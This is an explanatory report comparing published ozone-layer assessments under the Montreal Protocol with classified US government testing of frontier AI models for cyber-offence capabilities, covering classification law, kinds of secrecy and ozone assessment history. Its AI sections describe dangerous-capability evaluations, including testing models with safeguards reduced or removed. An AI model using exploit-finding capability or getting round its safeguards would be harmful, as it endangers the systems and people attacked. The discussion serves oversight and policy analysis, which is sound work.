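# Public ozone assessments and classified AI testing: how secrecy affects risk estimates, scrutiny and trust

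## Scientific assessment, classification and other ways of limiting access

Governments that regulate a hazardous technology depend on expert evidence about the harm it can do, and they can gather and weigh that evidence in public or in secret. Since 1989 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, have worked from published reports by international expert panels. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to measure the cyber capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models through a classified process. Officials want a sound estimate of the risk from both arrangements, which differ in who else can see the evidence. This access affects whether several governments can agree on the risk, whether outsiders can catch mistakes, and whether states believe what other states tell them.

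### Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams from the 1930s onwards. They do not burn and react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

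Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and starts again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limits the production and consumption of listed substances. The list at first covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. The parties can tighten the limits on substances already listed through an adjustment, which binds every party without new ratification.

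### Frontier models and tests for dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, code and other data, but they do not know in advance everything a finished model will be able to do, so they have to test it to find out.

To test a model for dangerous capabilities, evaluators give it tasks that would matter to someone planning harm. They might ask it to find an unknown software flaw and write code that exploits it, then record how often it succeeds and with how much help. Such flaws were the immediate concern behind the June 2026 order, which Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes as a response to new models, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting them.

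The US government's main testing unit for commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. A released model refuses many harmful requests, and evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

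How much harm an AI model causes depends on its capabilities, but also on who gets access to it, how quickly defenders repair their systems, and what attackers could have managed without it. Several governments might accept the same test result and still disagree about the danger, so a test alone is not enough to produce a shared risk estimate, meaning a judgment of a harm's likelihood and size that they all accept as a basis for decisions.

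### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a published expert review, written for decision-makers, of what is known, how certain it is and what follows under different policies. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced in UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years from 1990, using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels beforehand. Three panels now do this work, one on the science of the ozone layer, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics.

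Experts can estimate the effects of different policies without choosing between them. For example, they can estimate how much chlorine the stratosphere will hold if production of a chemical stops in ten years rather than twenty, and leave governments to choose the date. Under the terms of reference of the technology and economics panel, members present information relevant to policy but do not evaluate or recommend policies.

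A research paper has a narrower purpose than an assessment. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs would break down in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. It presented one team's new argument to other scientists, who could and did dispute it. In an assessment, scientists weigh that paper against the rest of the research in the field, including findings that conflict with it.

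An intelligence estimate looks more like an assessment, since its authors also weigh mixed evidence, state their confidence and write for people in power. But they write for one government, often drawing on informants, intercepted messages and satellite images, and they usually keep the result secret. Even when a government publishes a summary, readers elsewhere have to take the sources on trust.

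In a product test, a laboratory measures how one item performs under a set procedure, as in a car crash test. CAISI's evaluation of a single model is mostly this kind of test, so it would be unfair to criticize it for being narrower than an ozone assessment. A better comparison covers the whole arrangement in each field: who collects the evidence, who weighs it, and who may read the result.

### Classification under US rules

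Framing a policy as national security means presenting its subject mainly as a matter of protecting the state against adversaries and grave threats. This gives defence and intelligence agencies more influence and makes secrecy easier to justify. US AI policy is now framed this way. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists AI and autonomy, undersea technology, and space technology as its three priority areas for battlefield dominance.

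Framing by itself makes nothing secret in law. Classification is a formal government decision that disclosing information would damage national security, and it limits the information to cleared people who need it. The rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official holds classification authority, which comes from the president or by written delegation.
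- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official has reason to expect damage to national security from unauthorized disclosure, and can identify or describe that damage.

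A government test of whether a model can break into a power grid's software would easily meet these conditions. A test that a company runs on its own model, at its own expense and for its own use, is a harder case because the government neither owns nor controls the result.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. To read it, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their official work requires the information. A specialist with the highest clearance may therefore never see a particular test.

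The order also bars officials from classifying information if they have significant doubt about the need to. They may not use classification to conceal lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not apply it to basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". Atmospheric chemistry would ordinarily be exempt under that last rule. Research into why some models are good at finding software flaws may or may not be, and an official of the government that may want it kept secret decides what "clearly" means. Classification must also end, by default after ten years and usually after no more than 25, though even ten years is a long time for a result about a model that its developer may replace within months.

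Nearly all classification decisions are derivative, meaning that someone quotes or summarizes classified material, or follows a classification guide, and carries the marking into a new document. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, cites the last government-wide figures, for 2017, which were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. If an official classifies a procedure for testing AI models, the marking can spread in the same way to every later document that draws on it. Harper advocates reform, but the figures came from the government's own Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which has since stopped publishing them because agencies' data were so poor.

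People can request a declassification review, but the process is slow. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the final appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. In the same statement, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, named Executive Order 13526 as the source of the rules then in force. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately covers nuclear weapons information, but almost all other classification rests on the executive order. A president could therefore rewrite the protection for basic research without a vote in Congress.

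### Fundamental research and the directive of 1985

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, found that a good deal of technology had leaked, but that open scientific communication had contributed little to it. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under it, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies must classify it. They may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work of this kind, except where a statute provides for it.

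The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development, whose results firms and governments ordinarily restrict. This makes the protection a little circular, because it covers research that is ordinarily published anyway. A university study of ozone chemistry qualifies, but a company's work on its next frontier model does not. On a plain reading, neither does a government test whose participants agreed from the start to keep the results among themselves.

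The directive still stands, but it is under some strain. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, reaffirmed it in a memo that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, still treats it as current but describes its premise, that open research is an advantage, as under pressure. Congress has meanwhile used the directive's exception for statutes. As Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains, Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding universities for fundamental research in collaboration with listed foreign institutions. The list had 130 institutions in August 2026, most of them Chinese. The ban restricts whom researchers may work with but leaves them free to publish.

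### Secrecy without classification

Much of the non-public information about AI models has never been reviewed for classification. Information is withheld but unclassified when someone keeps it from the public by choice, under a contract, for commercial reasons or for fear of misuse.

A closed briefing is an oral presentation to selected officials or legislators that the public cannot attend. It may or may not include classified material. In autumn 2026 the US Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises on secrecy policy, discussed an earlier closed briefing about a system called the Automated Classification Management Environment. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog, gives the subject of the briefing and the organizations that presented it, but not what they told the board.

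Commercial confidentiality protects a firm against its rivals. When OpenAI published a technical report on its model GPT-4 in 2023, it left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Withholding information for fear of misuse treats it as an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November. Neither decision to withhold required government approval, and nobody outside the company had a formal right to appeal.

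Governments also restrict access to some unclassified information. In the United States, this category is called controlled unclassified information, which Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* describes as unclassified material that the government or its contractors must safeguard. The National Academies judged that this category had blurred the line that NSDD-189 drew between classified and open work. The line may blur further under a legislative proposal, reported in CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026), that would let the defense secretary withhold such material from people who request it under public-access laws.

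Legislators can also be denied information. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) analyses an order of 20 November 2026 that requires federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to follow White House instructions to withhold communications it considers privileged. The law firm doubts that such instructions override a subpoena. Still, an AI developer with a federal contract could be instructed to withhold communications about its dealings with an agency even if none of them were classified.

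A restricted evaluation is an AI model test whose methods, results or participants are disclosed only to selected parties. The restriction can rest on one or more of these grounds.

### Five things that can be open or secret

It is seldom useful to ask whether an assessment or a test is simply "secret". Officials and companies can open or close five parts of it separately:

- **The evidence**: the measurements and records themselves, such as readings of chlorine in the stratosphere or the log of what a model did during a test.
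- **The method**: the procedure that leads from evidence to conclusion, including the tasks evaluators set and how they score them.
- **The finding**: what the experts concluded, and how sure they are.
- **The threshold for action**: the point at which a finding obliges or permits someone to act.
- **The identity of the participants**: who did the work, who paid for it, and whose product they examined.

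The ozone panel on technology and economics deliberates in private but publishes its final reports. According to UNEP, observers may not attend its meetings, and only members and people they designate may see drafts or working materials. The panel does name its members and their affiliations, and anyone may send comments on its committees' reports, to which the committees' chairs must reply.

The division between public and secret information is different in US testing of AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that, under the June 2026 order, agencies are to build a classified benchmarking process and use it to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities are high enough to bring it under the order's voluntary framework. Neither the method nor the threshold is public. Some participants are known because NIST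 named the three developers that signed agreements in May, but its announcement gave the number of evaluations without any results.

The effect of secrecy on outsiders depends on what a government withholds. If it publishes a finding but keeps the evidence secret, other governments learn what it believes but cannot check whether it is right. If it publishes the evidence but not the threshold, a university laboratory could repeat the test, but a developer still could not work out on its own whether its next model would be covered.

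In practice the five parts overlap. Someone who knows the threshold and learns that a model has crossed it also learns something about what the model can do, and a detailed account of the method may teach a reader how to carry out the attack being tested. Under the White House order on classification, US officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An agency can therefore have a real reason to withhold a part of a test that looks harmless, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it is acting for that reason or out of habit.

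## How the ozone assessment panels work

### Article 6 and the terms of reference of 1989

Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties themselves assess the controls. They must convene the panels at least a year before each assessment and decide their members and tasks. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions through the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The article, as UNEP reproduces it, does not require anyone to publish those reports. A confidential report to governments would satisfy the wording, though it would be hard to keep one secret for long among 198 parties. The system's openness comes mostly from later rules and from practice.

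The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started the panel process in 1988, before the treaty entered into force. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004), the parties approved four panels at their first meeting in 1989, for science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and merged the technology and economics panels the following year. The first reports came out in 1989 and the next major round in 1991, well within the four-year limit. The 2022 scientific assessment was the tenth, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

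Under the 1989 terms of reference, which appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the science panel was to write four chapters (an introduction, polar ozone, global trends and model predictions) of 50 to 100 pages each, with a ten-page executive summary "understandable and useful to policy makers". Its experts had to have international standing in atmospheric science and come from as wide a range of countries as possible. The panel's chairs chose the experts and prepared the executive summary.

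A working group of the parties, not the panels, had to combine the four reports and use them to prepare recommendations on the controls. The Secretariat then had to send the combined report to every party at least eight months before the meeting that would assess the controls.

### What each panel does

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and on related atmospheric questions, including the links between ozone and climate. Hundreds of scientists take part. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of ozone loss on people and the environment, and its members work mainly on how light affects living things and chemical reactions. Its 1989 outline covered human health, plants, aquatic life, air quality and damage to materials.

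The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines what could replace a controlled substance, whether the replacement works and what it costs. Under its current terms of reference, from 2012, it should have about 18 to 22 members. Five committees of about 20 people each do the detailed work on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide (a fumigant), medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. About half the members of the panel and its committees should come from developing countries. Members serve voluntarily, which is a burden because TEAP publishes a progress report every year as well as its periodic assessments, and answers any other questions the parties send it.

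Governments have considerable control over the panels' structure and agenda. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, restructured TEAP's medical and chemicals committee and cut the reporting duties of two other committees to once every two years. The parties can also decline to ask the panels a question. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that they request more information from the panels on nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls. Lesotho withdrew the proposal during the same meeting, according to *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a summary by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations. The science panel has some freedom to raise such matters itself. Its co-chairs bring important new scientific issues to the parties'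 attention, according to *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which sponsors the scientific assessment jointly with UNEP.

### The scientific assessment of 2026

A scientific assessment takes more than two years to produce. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has posted a timetable for the 2026 edition that shows how much of this time is spent on review.

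In 2024, organisers circulated a discussion paper to the scientific community for comment and chose lead authors and a review editor. Chapter teams formed in January and February 2025. Their rough "zero order" draft was due by 7 April, and the lead authors discussed it with the steering committee in York on 16 and 17 April. A preliminary first draft was due by 31 July. The steering committee had most of August to read it, and external reviewers had from mid-September to mid-October. The authors set aside November and December to deal with the comments. A second draft, due on 31 January 2026, went to the steering committee in February and March and to external reviewers in late April. The final draft of the chapters was due on 30 June.

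The assessment could cite only papers accepted for publication by 1 June 2026. Its authors could not base a conclusion on a result that only a few colleagues had seen, or on a manuscript that a journal might still reject. Readers who doubt a conclusion can look up the paper behind it and check it for mistakes.

The Protocol's limits do not apply to ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a warning from new research that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. A chemical company with money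 at stake would want to examine such a claim closely, and it can do so when the claim is published in a journal paper.

The rule means that an assessment is always somewhat out of date. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole, the largest in a decade, reached its greatest extent on 18 September (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), eleven weeks after the authors' deadline for finishing the chapters. Such a delay does little harm for the ozone layer, because the chemicals that destroy it stay in the atmosphere for decades and one bad season does not change the trend.

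The panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to review the executive summary, which it planned to submit in September. The summary, since published, runs to 55 pages, more than five times the length set in 1989, and includes highlights and a summary of each chapter. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists the assessment's subjects as trends in ozone-depleting substances and in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs, which replaced them and warm the climate), global and polar ozone, the link between ozone and climate, and the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles at high altitude.

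The new edition replaces that of 2022. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that, if governments kept their policies in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 report is due on 31 December, nearly two months after the parties met in Kigali. Delegates there could not yet check the summary against the final chapters, so even in this system readers must take the findings on trust for part of each cycle.

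### Who chooses the authors and who controls the wording

The 2026 assessment has four co-chairs: Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of NOAA, Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. Under them, each chapter has its own team, and the one for ozone-depleting substances, for example, has three lead authors and seven others. Under the 1989 terms, the panel's chairs could select experts, while governments kept the right under Article 6 to decide the panels' overall composition.

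The process for choosing TEAP's members is more political. A government nominates each member, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for terms of up to four years. The co-chairs of TEAP's committees appoint the other committee members, in consultation with TEAP and each candidate's home government. Nobody who currently represents a party may serve. Members act as individual experts and may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups, including whoever nominated them.

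The authors also control the text of the scientific summary. NOAA calls the July gathering in Geneva the "Final Author Meeting", and the timetable has no stage at which governments approve the wording. TEAP's committees have similar control over their reports. TEAP must forward these to the parties unaltered, apart from editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted, though it may attach its own comments. TEAP's reports are written by consensus and must reflect minority views, so members who disagree can still make their objections known to governments.

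The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handles this last stage differently. Its authors write the chapters and draft a summary for policymakers, which government delegates then approve line by line in plenary. The authors attend and can object to changes that would contradict the chapters. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

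A good argument for the IPCC's method is that a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in a negotiation a year later. The ozone panels do without this commitment so that the summary can be in the scientists' own words, and governments remain free to challenge it. The scientists are still not entirely independent of governments. Two of the four co-chairs work for US federal agencies, which could in principle put pressure on them. The main protection is that scientists from many other countries write and review the same text.

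### Informing policy and recommending it

TEAP's terms of reference bar it from recommending policy or judging the success of a country's national plans, but allow it to present recommendations when the parties specifically ask for them. TEAP's handling of exemptions shows how these two provisions fit together.

A government can still ask permission to use some of a substance after the parties have phased it out. For methyl bromide, it must show that doing without it would cause significant market disruption and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. It submits its case by 24 January. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviews the case and publishes a first recommendation, normally in May. The government can respond, the committee issues a final recommendation, and the parties decide at the end of the year. In making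 its recommendations, the committee only applies the parties' test to one country's crops. TEAP does not address the policy question of whether the world should tolerate any methyl bromide at all.

This line is harder to keep to when the subject is money. The Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to comply with the Protocol, and governments refill it every three years after TEAP estimates the need. In May 2026 a TEAP task force estimated that the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. Delegates questioned the estimate for days in Bangkok that July. Japan asked about the assumption that all 19 developing countries that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to cut HFCs, would do so, and TEAP conceded that this was optimistic. The United States complained that the task force had priced "maximalist" scenarios. China and Indonesia,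 among others, wanted the fund to match the needs TEAP had identified. The parties drew up guidance for a supplementary report.

In November governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total was little more than half of the lower figure in TEAP's May estimate. Revisions in the supplementary report may account for part of the gap, but governments were not bound by the estimate. They all argued from the same published numbers, and a delegation that disliked the estimated total could point to the assumption it wanted changed.

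### How open the panels are

TEAP keeps its drafts closed, and its terms of reference set no date for releasing them. Of the five things that officials can open or close, this closes the finding for a few months, until the final report appears, and part of the method permanently, because outsiders never see which earlier conclusions the members abandoned or why. The usual defence is that experts speak more freely and change their minds more easily in private, and that a leaked draft could move markets or harden a government's position. Anyone may still submit information to TEAP with prior notice, and TEAP can invite them to present it in person. The science panel opens its drafts somewhat further, since reviewers from outside the author teams read two successive versions.

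Industry members pose a different problem, which is conflict of interest. A member has a reason to call a substitute ready if their employer holds the patent on it, and unready if their employer sells the product it would replace. Excluding industry members would reduce these conflicts but leave the panel knowing less, because the people who know whether a factory can make foam without a given chemical often work for companies that make foam or sell the chemical.

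TEAP handles conflicts of interest through disclosure and recusal. Members must declare potential conflicts every year, report material changes within 30 days, and state who pays for their participation. They must declare patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, including those of a partner or dependant, as well as any significant advice to a government on carrying out the Protocol. A current interest counts as a conflict if a reasonable person would think that it significantly impairs the member's objectivity, or appears to, or that it gives someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, on the view that a panel should include people who disagree.

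A member with a conflict of interest may have to stay out of the decision, or out of the discussion as well. The co-chairs try to settle the matter by consultation, with an outside mediator if that fails. An advisory body of officers from the parties' meetings can give confidential advice. As a last resort, three-quarters of TEAP can bar a TEAP member from a defined area of work. Dismissing the member altogether takes a smaller majority, two-thirds, though a dismissed member may appeal to the parties.

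These rules have gaps. They exclude expired interests, so a chemist who left a manufacturer last month may have nothing to declare unless the old tie could still affect the current work. Colleagues who will have to keep working with the member decide the hardest cases. Still, the rules give critics something definite to check, at least where the disclosures are complete.

A member may refuse to disclose an interest if doing so would seriously harm national security, a court case, future patent rights or the confidentiality of commercial, government or industrial information. The ozone regime therefore has its own national security exception, but a member who uses it must declare that they are withholding something and stay out of every discussion and decision on related topics. Other people may not learn what the interest is, but they know that it exists and that the member was excluded because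 of it.

The evidence also includes confidential information. TEAP's code of conduct forbids members to profit from non-public information they obtain through their work, which suggests that they see some. Each party also reports its yearly production, imports and exports of controlled substances. Since 1989, parties have been able to mark figures as confidential, and the Secretariat then publishes them only in aggregate. Without this option, a country with a single producer would reveal that company's output. An outside analyst may therefore be unable to check a particular country's figures, even if the method and final conclusion are public.

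The threshold for action is always public, since anyone can read the limits in the treaty and the criteria for exemptions. The bargaining over them is a little less public. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names the countries that speak in plenary, but it doesn't name individual speakers when it reports on the smaller group negotiating the fund.

When production figures are confidential, scientists can partly make up for this by measuring the air, as they did when they detected illicit production of CFC-11. They are now studying HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. In Kigali, the science and technology panels described a continuing difference between the emissions that countries report and those that scientists infer from the atmosphere. The parties asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged, but did not require, governments to share emissions estimates based on observations.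 The monitoring network also has large gaps in coverage, particularly in the Global South. Governments discussed new stations at the same meeting but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries.

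## How ozone assessments led governments to tighten controls

### National estimates, 1976 to 1984

For ten years after Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, governments relied mainly on national reviews to judge how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy. The best known came from the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the Academy's estimate of the loss rose from 7.5 per cent in 1976 to 16.5 per cent in 1979. It then fell to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984, according to a timeline by the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT).

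The basic theory had hardly changed in that time. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues attributed most of the variation between forecasts to the reaction rates modellers used. Laboratories kept measuring these rates more accurately, and chemists kept finding reactions missing from the models. Some reactions bind chlorine in harmless compounds and others release it again, so a new rate for one of them could change the forecast by several percentage points.

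Governments didn't always follow the reviews. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Academy's 1976 report upheld the theory but advised the US government to postpone regulation. A month later, two federal agencies proposed to phase out CFCs in spray cans anyway. In 1979, while the Academy was doubling its estimate, a British government report questioned the value of such estimates because scientists understood ozone depletion so poorly. When a UNEP committee met in Paris that November to prepare an international summary, it had both countries' new reports.

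Measurements could not yet show whether ozone was declining. A 1981 paper in UNEP's files describes three statistical analyses of ground-based ozone records for 1970 to 1979, one of them by Du Pont, then the largest producer of CFCs. All three found a slight increase in ozone, too small to distinguish from zero. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for research and the exchange of information, but they failed to agree on worldwide limits for CFCs.

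### The international assessment of 1985

About 150 scientists from 11 countries then wrote a single assessment, *Atmospheric ozone* (1985), which WMO published jointly with UNEP, the European Commission, the West German research ministry and three US agencies (NASA, NOAA and the Federal Aviation Administration). Because the assessment had so many sponsors, negotiators who disliked its conclusions could not easily dismiss them as another country's view.

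Johnston and colleagues wrote the chapter on predictions. The papers of the previous four years rested on many different assumptions, so instead of reviewing them, Johnston and colleagues drew up standard scenarios and invited modelling groups to run these with the same reaction rates and figures for sunlight. Each group kept its own treatment of how air moves. Six groups, including one from Du Pont, used one-dimensional models, in which a single column of air stands for the whole atmosphere.

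In these models, holding emissions of the two main CFCs at their 1980 level indefinitely led to an eventual ozone loss of about 5 to 9 per cent. If emissions grew until the stratosphere held 15 parts per billion of chlorine, the loss from chlorine alone was 9 to 22 per cent. Rising methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide would offset part of this, leaving a loss of roughly 4 to 14 per cent. At 8 parts per billion of chlorine, with the other gases also rising, the results ranged from a tiny gain to a loss of 5 per cent. Some two-dimensional models, which distinguish latitudes, showed larger losses in temperate and polar regions than the global average.

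These ranges were no narrower than before. The first matches the range Johnston and colleagues gave for a 1981 international assessment. But negotiators could now see how much of the difference came from emissions, which they could control, and how much from the choice of model. A single headline figure does not separate the two. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues, who chaired later assessments, recalled the 1981 estimate as up to about 15 per cent by the middle of the century, probably because they were thinking of a different emissions path.

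In May 1985, Joe Farman's British group reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent in the southern spring, a loss that none of the models had predicted. The hole was still unexplained throughout the treaty talks. Benedick (2005), who had led the US delegation, told the Senate that it did not fit the theoretical models and could have had natural causes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still collecting the decisive measurements from aircraft over Antarctica. NOAA's *Milestones in the History of Ozone* lists the proof that human activity caused the hole under 1988. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) states that the scientific basis for the 1987 controls was a theoretical prediction that continued growth in CFCs and halons would eventually destroy a lot of ozone. Governments agreed to halve CFC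 use because of that prediction, before anyone had shown that CFCs had already done measurable damage.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

The evidence of actual damage came six months later, in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel announced its main findings. NASA had set up the panel in October 1986 with NOAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, WMO and UNEP. More than 100 scientists took part, under Robert Watson of NASA. They were to check the Antarctic reports and a claim, based on satellite data, that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year across the globe.

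Most scientific reviews summarize published papers, but this panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite records, as Watson explains in the report's *Introduction*. The ground records came from Dobson instruments, which measure the total ozone overhead. Ozone rises and falls with the 11-year solar cycle and with a shift in tropical winds about every 28 months, so the panel estimated these effects and removed them before looking for a trend.

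Between 30 and 64 degrees north, a belt that covers most of Europe and the United States, annual average ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. Winter losses were 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, and larger at higher latitudes, whereas models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. South of 60 degrees south, ozone appeared to have fallen by at least 5 per cent all year round since 1979, and by more than half over Antarctica in spring. The panel judged that the weight of evidence strongly pointed to man-made chlorine as the main cause of the Antarctic loss. It had too few ground measurements to assess ozone changes in the tropics or the rest of the southern hemisphere.

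The panel rejected the satellite claim. Both satellite instruments relied on a plate that scattered sunlight into them, and the plate had deteriorated in orbit. Earlier analysts had misjudged how fast it deteriorated, which made the ozone loss look much too large. After the panel calibrated the satellite data against ground stations, the loss from 1978 to 1985 totalled 2 or 3 per cent, and a good part of that was probably because the sun had weakened over those years. Because a panel set up largely by NASA had rejected an alarming result from NASA's own satellite, the panel's smaller figures were harder to dismiss as exaggeration.

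WMO reports that independent groups made five further analyses of the same ground data, using different statistical methods. They found winter losses of 3.2 to 4.0 per cent over 17 years, compared with the panel's 4.4 per cent for the same latitudes. A separate study in the Soviet Union gave results in line with theirs. With two more years of data, the winter loss was 1.8 per cent per decade at 35 degrees north, 2.3 at 45 degrees and 2.7 at 55 degrees. None of the summer trends was statistically significant. These checks lowered the estimate slightly but still showed a winter loss, and scientists could make them only because they had the station records.

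The panel's findings may well explain why Du Pont changed its position on CFCs. Early in March 1988 the company told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, it said it would stop making the CFCs covered by the Protocol. The European Community decided a year later to phase them out by 2000, and governments declared the same aim at the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. The findings cannot explain the US Senate's vote to approve ratification of the Protocol, which took place the day before the announcement.

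### Adjustments and amendments

The Helsinki meeting produced only a declaration. To change the binding limits, the parties can add new substances through an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, or speed up the schedule for listed substances through an adjustment. Article 2 of the Protocol bases the decision to adjust on the assessments required by Article 6.

A party that wants an adjustment proposes it through the Secretariat, which must send the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus, and they always have. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the industrialised ones. The decision normally takes effect six months after the UN, as depositary of the treaty, notifies the parties,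 and it binds even those that voted against it.

A government that joins the Protocol accepts in advance that other governments may tighten its obligations. This is easier to accept because any tightening is tied to published assessments, which give the government months to study the evidence and prepare objections.

Birmpili (2018) describes in *Montreal Protocol at 30* how the parties used both procedures as knowledge grew, until they had phased out nearly 100 substances. The table pairs the main decisions with the assessments that came before them. Dates are for industrialised countries unless noted, and developing countries usually had at least ten years longer.

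| Assessment | Decision | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988; panel reports, 1989 | London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000; add carbon tetrachloride (to end by 2000) and methyl chloroform (by 2005) |
| Panel reports, 1991; supplement on methyl bromide, 1992 | Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996; add methyl bromide and HCFCs |
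| Panel reports, 1994 | Vienna, 1995 | End methyl bromide by 2010; set a final date for HCFCs in developing countries (2040) |
| Panel reports, 1994 | Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries; require licences for trade |
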